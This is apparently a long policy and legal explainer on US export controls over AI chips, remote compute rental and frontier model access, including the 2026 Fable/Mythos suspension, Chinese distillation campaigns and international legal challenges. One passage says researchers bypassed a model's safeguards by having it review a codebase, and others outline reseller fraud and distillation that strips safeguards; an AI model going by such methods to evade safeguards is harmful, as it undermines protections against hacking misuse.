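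The way computing power is counted could weaken the limit in two ways. BIS adds up the computing power within one data centre or across "linked" ones that share work as a unified whole. Several sites that train one model together would count as linked, but a Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites and use them to answer customers' questions, since that work is easy to split up. Lawyers also differ in how they describe the count. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes one total for all the covered companies a site serves, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to keep a count for each customer group. If the limit applies to each group separately, five Chinese start-ups could rent 700 chips each in the same building.

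BIS can also use a rule from 2023 to deal with small data centres. It now interprets that rule as already requiring a licence when a covered company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, apparently whatever the site's size. This surprised the industry, which had heard the opposite, and BIS is encouraging companies that may have broken the 2023 rule to report themselves. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for everything in the new rule.

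The rule also covers some indirect access. A Singaporean company with no Chinese owners would count towards the limit if it rented chips to train a model for a Chinese customer, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Companies that use the chips only for recommendation systems, such as product suggestions in an online shop, can be exempt if the supplier files a report.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there were never exported. In principle, a Chinese company could still rent 10,000 chips in Texas.

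### Checking the customer's customers

A server maker usually does not know who rents its machines, so the new rule requires it to ask. It should obtain records of the foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. "Knowledge" in the EAR already includes awareness of a high probability of such a use, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking.

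US export controls still apply after the chips are sold. If a data centre in Norway buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to Alibaba, the US Bureau of Industry and Security treats the rental as a new transfer. The operator then needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with an American company. Suppliers that ship without a licence have to warn the buyer about this requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

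Data centres already providing a "significant" amount of computing power to the listed companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule does not define "significant", but A&O Shearman thinks it is reasonable to expect that anything above 12 million TPP would count. Operators that miss the deadline may face restrictions on future exports.

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. BIS considers chips sent to these countries especially likely to be diverted to China, and it can add other countries to the list. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt as long as the supplier reports the shipments every month. American cloud companies can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment, while their Malaysian competitors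 have to apply. The 12-million limit still applies to American operators abroad.

The Brazilian start-up in the earlier example could keep renting Nvidia chips from the Malaysian data centre because its headquarters are not in a listed country. But if the data centre is Malaysian-owned, it now needs a licence for its next shipment of chips, and BIS will consider how well Malaysia cooperates on enforcement. If the start-up sold a model to a hospital company in Shanghai, the computing power it rented could count towards the data centre's limit.

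BIS also made it harder for Chinese companies to design their own AI chips and have a foreign factory make them. BIS already presumed that advanced processors were AI chips unless the factory could show otherwise. The new rule removes some of the ways to show otherwise when the designer is in China or some other countries, or has a parent company there.

### Who has to obey, and what BIS can do if they don't

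BIS cannot simply inspect foreign data centres, so it depends on the companies that sell chips and servers, and the data centres that buy them, to make the remote-access rule work. The sellers have a strong reason to comply. A supplier that knowingly sent $30 million worth of servers to a prohibited data centre could face a civil penalty of up to $60 million, and its employees could face prosecution. Many of the biggest sellers are American or have large American operations.

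A foreign data centre has different incentives because a Chinese customer may be its largest source of revenue. A dishonest operator can hide that customer behind a shell company or a reseller, and an honest one can be fooled about who the customer is. In either case, the California seller's paperwork may be in order.

If a foreign operator ignores the rule, BIS can refuse licences for its next chips and send suppliers "is-informed" letters, which tell a particular company that a specified export now needs a licence. Putting the operator on the Entity List is a heavier punishment because it also affects sellers that never received a letter. BIS can also fine an operator that has American assets. The Commerce Department has said it could respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations if countries tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access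 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Most of these punishments work only on an operator that will want more American chips, spare parts or software support. They are weaker against a company that has already bought all the chips it needs, or one that exists only to serve a single Chinese customer and can close when BIS notices.

BIS also has to be willing to act. The US government suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

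### Has Congress changed the controls?

As of December 4, 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it before it could change the chip controls. A defence bill has become law every year for decades, but a similar chip provision was dropped from the previous one after Nvidia lobbied against it.

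The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell series (including the B200) to China and some other countries for at least 18 months, and it has its own provisions on remote access. An earlier version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 2 in January, would have let Congress block individual licences through a joint resolution, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed it because it would limit the president's freedom to set chip policy. A statutory ban would be much harder to reverse than the H20 ban was in 2025.

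The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced chips be trackable after they go abroad. Nvidia had previously said such tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But shortly before the bills cleared their last committee, the company announced that it would require some foreign cloud customers to install software that can track where their processors are.

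Under the Match Act, which covers chipmaking machines, American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to align their restrictions on sales to China. The administration would then have to impose controls that reach companies in those countries. Negotiators softened one part of the bill, which would now require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines it has already sold to China, instead of banning the work outright.

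## Can the United States decide who abroad may use an American AI model?

Access to an AI model is easier to withdraw than a chip, which stays in a data centre in Malaysia even if Washington later changes its rules. The model's owner has to provide access each time someone uses it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on servers that they or their cloud partners run. Customers use an app, or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), and receive only the model's answers. The US government can therefore cut off a model's users in every country by giving an order to one American company, without help from foreign police.

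The Brazilian start-up in the earlier example built its product on a model file that nobody can take back. If it had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 instead, its product would have stopped working on the evening of June 12, 2026.

This kind of control is limited by how well the company knows who its users are. It typically sees an email address, a payment method and a rough location, all of which a determined user can fake. The company also cannot take back answers it has already sent, and a rival laboratory can train its own model on them.

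### How the government shut off two models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains that national security agencies were to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and that developers could then ask whether an unreleased model was strong enough to qualify for review. Under section 3(c), the order does not create a mandatory licence. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, read that clause as the end of proposals for an "FDA for AI", but noted that a mandatory system would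 need the same kind of test.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It was essentially Mythos 5, the latest Mythos model, with added safeguards. An American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The researchers worked at Amazon, according to the newsletter article *Fable's return and fallout*.

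At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of Mythos or Fable, and it counted use of the models by any foreign person, anywhere in the world, as one of these. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including US customers.

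The letter gave no details of the threat. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the technique to consist of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its case, so outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified the order. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence services, but they found no precedent for extending that worry to every foreigner in every country.

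On June 26 a second letter from Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as well as the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable, so the general public still had neither model. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards against the technique the Amazon researchers found. Anthropic restored access worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown.

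At the same time, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, which it had been showing to the government for about a month. On June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had expected to stagger the release, but not to have the government approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners. OpenAI complied but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this should not become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

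### Why the order covered foreigners inside the United States

Under the Export Administration Regulations, an export can take place entirely within the United States. If an engineer in Boston shows controlled technical drawings to an Iranian colleague at the next desk, the regulations treat this as an export to Iran, because the colleague can take the knowledge home. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The regulations do not count permanent residents or refugees as foreign persons, so the rule mainly affects people on temporary visas.

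A Commerce Department directive applied the same idea to models. Under it, a Canadian researcher on a work visa at Anthropic's San Francisco office could not use Fable, even if she had helped build it. Lawyers doubt that using a model over a network counts as receiving technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the directive.

The order was also much harder to carry out than an ordinary country block because it covered people by nationality. AI companies routinely refuse connections from certain countries, which stops most people in Shanghai but not a Chinese citizen in Boston. Checking nationality requires asking for documents. With business customers, the AI company may see only an employer's account, not the person using it, so the employer would have to check its own staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised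 developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such checks.

During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. If the company can now identify its foreign users, a second order like the first might not interrupt Americans' access. That would also make such an order politically easier for the government to issue, since no American voters would lose a product they used.

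### Is the "voluntary" review a licence?

The administration reportedly finished the framework for pre-release reviews in early August but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on October 13, and outsiders did not know which models it covers, who may see its text, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The last question matters a good deal to the UK, whose AI Security Institute tested Fable's safeguards before its launch. If the framework forbids such sharing, a foreign government could first learn what a model can do when its citizens start using it or when somebody uses it against them.

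Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. He made the full argument in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, where he argued that no single step created a licence, but the steps together work as one. In June the government showed that it could take a model off the market in an evening. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI for a limited release, and OpenAI, which had seen what happened to Anthropic, agreed. Officials then told OpenAI when it could go ahead. A company planning its next release therefore has a strong reason to ask the government first, despite the assurance in section 3(c).

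This complaint comes from the right as well as from Trump's opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 release. The best evidence for that conclusion came later, from Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force. According to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, he said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

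This arrangement still differs from a licence. A developer does not have to apply for anything and can lawfully release a model unless it receives a letter. OpenAI's restrictions lasted less than two weeks. A company willing to take the risk could challenge such a letter in court, although Anthropic, which had better reasons than most to do so, chose to negotiate. But an ordinary licence comes with published criteria and usually a way to appeal, and companies have neither here. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggested that officials could keep the tests secret but publish a threshold of computing power or ability, so that developers would at least know whether the review applied to them.

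Conner and Anthropic agree that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release, and both want Congress to set the procedure. Conner would give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

Foreign users have no say in these decisions. When the government loosened its restrictions in stages, it gave American organisations access first. Banks in Frankfurt face many of the same hackers as banks in New York, but would have had to wait longer for the best tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) treats access for organisations outside the United States as an open question.

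### The limits companies set for themselves

American AI companies already refuse many foreign customers without a government order. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Since September 2025 it has also refused companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, from China or another country it does not serve. This policy resembles BIS's Affiliates Rule, but Anthropic wrote it and applies it to its own customers. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024.

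For China, these limits went well beyond what the law required, because BIS had long held that remote use of software, like renting computing power, was not an export. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act by July 2026. The act would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled technology.

Resellers have also evaded these limits on a large scale by buying or stealing access to American models and selling it to customers whom the companies would refuse. They open accounts in bulk under false names, pay with fake or stolen cards, and sometimes use the credentials of legitimate businesses. When Anthropic closes one account, another replaces it. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed in ordinary customers' requests to hide the rest.

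Anthropic now looks for patterns that connect accounts and tries to identify the organisation behind them so it can ban the whole group. It can also require users it suspects to prove their identity. Stricter checks would catch more false accounts, but every honest customer would have to go through them too.

### How distillation works

According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories also use resellers to collect Claude's answers for distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. A laboratory sends the teacher many questions or tasks, saves the answers, and adjusts the student's weights until the student produces similar answers. The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can learn how to work through a problem as well as what the solution is. A laboratory can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and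 use the grades as rewards in further training.

AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model secretly and against the competitor's terms of service.

Distillation replaces only part of a model's training. A laboratory first pretrains the model on vast amounts of data, which gives it its basic abilities and takes a great deal of compute. Post-training then refines how the model handles particular kinds of task. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training, and so the smaller updates that laboratories release between major models.

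But a copied model does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic's own research found that a model trained on another model's saved answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when those answers contain little about either subject, because it picks up general reasoning. The research also found large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories had collected.

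### The accusations

As early as 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI sent American lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on models from OpenAI and other labs, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

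Anthropic followed on February 23 with accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A busy programmer could reach the average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, so the accounts looked suspicious only when studied together. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic said it had traced some of the accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and that details of others matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

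By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese laboratories and gave totals for five of them.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | Trained its Qwen models on Claude's written-out reasoning |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | Passed some customers' requests to Claude and saved answers for training |
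| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | Did much the same |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | Collected and cleaned up Claude's reasoning to train its GLM models |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor basis for ranking the laboratories. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. The other two laboratories mostly used intermediaries. Anthropic alleged that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors and that MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company.

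If the claims about Moonshot and DeepSeek are right, some of their customers were using Claude without knowing it. Anthropic saw one user, who it thought was probably connected to the Chinese military, load surveillance footage into what he believed was Moonshot's Kimi model. The requests rerouted to Claude also contained working passwords for a Russian government database.

Only Anthropic has the account records behind these claims, and it competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against them. But OpenAI and Google have described similar attempts on their own models, and three federal agencies made their own accusation against six Chinese companies in September. It is reasonable to believe that large-scale distillation took place, but much less certain how much it improved the Chinese models.

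### Was Kimi K3 copied from Fable?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Soon afterwards, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information indicating that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop it, according to The Indian Express's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. Moonshot said its gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. China's commerce ministry said the American threats had no factual or legal basis and promised countermeasures if they substantively harmed Chinese interests.

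The dates make the strongest version of the accusation unlikely. The public could use Fable for three days in June and then again from July 1, so Moonshot had at most about a month of access before releasing its model. It could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but it must have done most of the work before Fable was available. Anthropic's September findings don't settle the matter, because the Moonshot campaign they describe targeted Opus, an older family of Claude models.

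The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argued that Kimi K3's results fit the accusation. The model did well on general tests but lagged on hacking tasks, and Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers copied from Claude would contain little about hacking. That is suggestive, but a laboratory that hadn't trained its model much on hacking would get the same pattern. And answers copied from Opus could explain the pattern as well as answers copied from Fable.

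Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought Moonshot had probably distilled Fable, but that this was "nothing close to the whole story". He thought many of Kimi K3's gains came from its size. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), more than any earlier open model. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand, probably for training. If he is right, the servers may have mattered more than the copying.

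### What has the government done about it?

American companies have no easy way to sue over distillation. American copyright law requires a human author, so a model's answers probably have no copyright of their own. Breach of contract and fraud are clearer claims, but an American court's judgment is hard to enforce against a company in Beijing. Officials have therefore talked about sanctions. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that financial sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation.

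The government had not carried out the Entity List threat by mid-October, and the other measures it has announced since August mostly address different problems. Neither the order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies nor the November rule on remote access to chips would stop a laboratory from opening another false account with Anthropic.

The companies' own defences may be having more effect. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported that Zhipu had missed the planned date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved. This came from one unnamed person, and Zhipu was also short of compute.

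But defences vary between companies, and laboratories can target the weakest. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker protection.

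## Are these rules lawful, and do other governments accept them?

A Malaysian data centre now needs American permission to rent more than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips to Chinese companies, even though neither party is American and the chips stay in Malaysia. The United States has a good argument under international law for some rules of this kind and a poor one for others, but almost no court can rule on them. Most other governments have gone along with the rules, and China has written similar ones of its own.

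### Which rules protect American security?

The export rules rest mainly on the protective principle, which lawyers usually apply to conduct such as espionage, counterfeiting and some acts of terrorism. The principle would easily cover a ban on selling missile parts to a hostile army.

The AI chip rules are close to it. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS argues that rented computing power can train and run models that help develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber-espionage. It calls the new limit "a logical extension of existing controls", because a Chinese company already needed a licence to receive the chips themselves. The limit also does not cover weaker chips or small amounts of computing power, so BIS can say that it aimed the rule at a particular danger.

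The Huawei version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule is harder to defend because it covers ordinary goods that the US government does not consider dangerous. A French company can sell its robot vacuum cleaner almost anywhere, but it may need a licence to sell one to Huawei if a factory made the chips inside with certain American machines. The government's stated reason is that a listed company could divert ordinary goods to a military user. That worry is reasonable for one company, but it becomes less convincing as the Entity List grows to hundreds of companies, many of which mostly make commercial products.

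The Affiliates Rule would extend the list much further, but it is a poor fit for the worry about diversion. It is based on ownership rather than control, and it adds together the stakes of different companies on the list, according to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). Suppose a British family owns half of a company and fifty listed companies own 1% each. The rule would cover that company, although no listed company could direct it. It would not cover a company in which one listed company holds 49% and thousands of small shareholders hold the rest, although the listed company might well be in charge. One advantage of the rule is that sellers can check a percentage more easily than they can find out who makes the decisions.

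The government has also weakened its own case by bargaining with these rules. In 2025 it suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending export restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. It has also offered to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue, though those chips are much more plausibly dangerous than household goods such as vacuum cleaners. When a government bargains with a measure, other countries can reasonably ask whether the measure was ever about security. Some of these trades do serve security, however. Rare earths go into missiles and fighter jets, so a steady supply of them is a security interest too, and every arms control treaty trades one security measure for another.

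### Where could another government sue?

The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states only if both have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in 1985, after the court agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels there. Some older friendship treaties, including a 1956 treaty with the Netherlands, still allow disputes to go to the court. But these treaties exempt measures that protect a country's essential security, and they probably would not cover a dispute over sales to China.

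The United States cannot refuse a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in the same way, because every member accepts its dispute panels. The WTO's main treaty bans most export restrictions but has an exception for essential security. The exception covers, among other things, trade that supplies an army and measures taken in "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States argues that no panel may second-guess a country that invokes it.

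A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to reach Central Asia, and Russia invoked the exception. The panel held that each country may generally define its own security interests, but must do so in good faith and may not relabel a trade interest as a security one. Russia still won, because the two countries were in armed conflict and the panel found it plausible that the restrictions were related to the conflict.

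In 2022 other panels ruled against the United States over its tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding no emergency that could justify them. A complaint about AI chips would be harder to win, because the chips have obvious military uses. China filed one in December 2022, two months after the first chip controls, but did not ask for a panel in the next three years.

A victory would have achieved little, because the losing side can appeal, and an appealed ruling has no effect until the WTO's Appellate Body decides. That body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States has blocked appointments to it for years. The United States appealed the steel rulings, so it does not have to obey them.

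Foreign governments cannot sue the United States in American courts either, unless it agrees, because it has sovereign immunity. Congress has also barred everyone except the federal government from enforcing WTO agreements in those courts.

A country's own courts can still decide whether an American rule has effect on their territory. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies that had American parents or used American technology from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, cited the rule when it refused to deliver equipment it had sold to a French buyer for use in the Soviet Union. A court in The Hague ordered it to deliver. The judge found that the American rule was not justified by nationality, the protective principle or effects in the United States. Britain and France told their companies to honour their contracts,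 and Reagan lifted the restrictions that November.

The reasoning would be hard to reconcile with much of today's Foreign Direct Product Rule. But it mattered in 1982 because European governments wanted the pipeline, and they have shown much less interest in defending Huawei's right to buy hard drives.

### What could a company argue in an American court?

A company has a slightly better chance than a government of challenging the rules successfully. American courts' usual presumption that a statute applies only within the country would not help it, because the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) refers expressly to "foreign persons". But courts also read unclear statutes in ways that comply with international law. ECRA covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and a company could argue that this means only the jurisdiction that international law allows. It could also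 argue that Congress told the government to impose controls without other countries only to protect specific security and foreign policy interests.

Getting a judge to consider these arguments is the harder part. ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies. A company can still claim that BIS acted wholly outside its powers, but it must then show that BIS violated a clear and specific prohibition.

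Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, went to court after BIS put it on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labour. It argued that Congress had created the list for threats such as weapons and terrorism, not for human rights abuses. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. The court relied partly on a clause that lets the Commerce Department take any other action necessary to carry out the Act, as long as no law prohibits it. BIS still cites that clause among its powers, including in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) notes that Congress deliberately drafted the Act broadly, and expects courts to uphold decisions made under it.

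Two rulings from 2026 suggest that this deference has limits. Both came from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, so they concern government purchasing rather than exports. A divided panel of the same appeals court accepted the Pentagon's security reasons for excluding Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. But in August a federal judge in California found most of the administration's wider measures against the company illegal. She wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. She cited as evidence that officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model while calling the company a danger. A company challenging the Affiliates Rule could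 make a similar point about the trade for rare earths, if a court heard its case.

### Was renting out chips ever an export?

The November 2026 rule on remote access raises a narrower legal question, because BIS told companies for years that it did not regulate renting out computing power. It took that position in a 2009 advisory opinion, and in 2011 it added that a cloud company did not need export licences for the foreign technicians who maintained its systems. In a third opinion, in 2014, it applied similar reasoning to controlled software that customers use online but never download.

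BIS also acted as though it needed a new law when it lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, but it issued the rule while the Act was still a bill. WilmerHale points out that the rule tells data centres already serving Chinese companies to get a licence within 90 days, but does not identify the prohibition they would otherwise be breaking. Congress may settle the question of authority for the future if it passes the chip provisions now attached to the defence bill.

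BIS can defend the new rule more simply as a regulation of chips, which are plainly goods. It has long set conditions on how foreign buyers use the goods they receive. On this view, a data centre in Norway needs a licence because it put American chips to a forbidden use, whether or not it exported a service. This is probably the government's best argument, but it is weaker when the operator bought the chips years ago without any such condition.

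BIS's claim that a rule from October 2023 already restricted such rentals is much weaker. That rule covered chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say that this included renting chips to such an entity (National Law Review, 2026). In May 2025 BIS warned the industry only that data centres might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It would have been strange to give such a narrow warning if a broader ban was already in force.

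American courts are reluctant to let an agency punish people under a reading of its rules that they had no fair chance to know about. ECRA allows courts to review penalties, so a data centre that BIS fined for rentals in 2024 could make this argument in court. BIS may not want a court to decide the question. A company that reports itself, as BIS has asked, and then settles gives up this defence, which is its best.

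BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was split on whether to issue it.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The June 2026 order that made Anthropic switch off Fable and Mythos went further than the chip rule because it involved no goods. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued over the order on June 23. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work in Canada, and NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reported that the order cut them off immediately. Legion told the court that the harm was "existential" because it could not win back the ground it lost while rivals kept working. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion's chief executive,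 Arthur Rothrock, said he sued because the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

Legion argued that the order exceeded ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Act's wording gives this argument some support. ECRA's definition of an export covers sending an item out of the country and releasing "technology or source code" to foreigners inside it. Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers, and Legion's programmers received only the model's answers. BIS's 2014 opinion also favored Legion's argument. But Legion would have faced the same obstacles as Changji Esquel, and in Legion's case the government was warning about hacking tools.

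No court decided who was right. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the Commerce Department lifted the order. Judges sometimes decide a dispute that is already over if it is likely to happen again and always ends too quickly for a trial. Legion could have asked for that, but it had regained access to its model and had a software business to run. The government therefore still has the power it claimed in June, at least until another customer sues.

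### The machines Washington could not control alone

In October 2022 BIS restricted sales of American chipmaking machines to China, but ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan could still sell many of theirs there. American manufacturers were losing orders while Chinese chipmakers could still buy some of what they needed, so the United States needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict their companies' sales too.

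The three governments reached an agreement in January 2023 and never published it. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September. Neither government's rule named China. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, as Chinese chipmakers took delivery of earlier orders and bought what they still could.

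BIS then tried to go further without the Dutch, claiming authority in October 2023 over two older ASML models because they contained American parts, however few. Dutch politicians objected. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence for the same two models, so that ASML would apply to it instead of to BIS. The Dutch accepted the restriction but wanted to make the licensing decisions themselves. BIS exempts the Netherlands and Japan from some of its wider rules on these machines partly because they have controls of this kind.

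The Match Act would strain that arrangement, because it threatens to regulate allies' companies directly if talks with their governments fail. The threat might speed up an agreement, but it would also show the Dutch that their own licences had given them less independence than they thought.

Cremean lists damage to relations with allies among the risks of overzealous export controls. So far, there is little sign of an ally refusing to cooperate on chips. A 1996 European Union law forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran, but the EU has not extended it to the chip rules. Allies object when Washington decides for them, but they mostly agree that China should not have the best machines.

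### China's own long-distance rules

China has responded by copying the American method. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and threatened to punish anyone in another country who passed Chinese supplies on. China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), and the three materials are used in chips, satellites and weapons.

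In October 2025, ten days after BIS published the Affiliates Rule, China announced controls on rare earths that closely resembled American ones.

| | American rules | China's October 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign products with domestic content | Usually covered if controlled American parts exceed 25% of the value, with lower limits for some countries and goods | Foreign-made magnets and some other goods, if listed Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1% of the value |
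| Foreign products made with domestic technology | Covered by the Foreign Direct Product Rule | Covered for rare earths and magnets made with Chinese technology |
| Companies at least 50% owned by listed ones | Covered by the Affiliates Rule | Covered |
| Position on December 5, 2026 | In force, except for the Affiliates Rule | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

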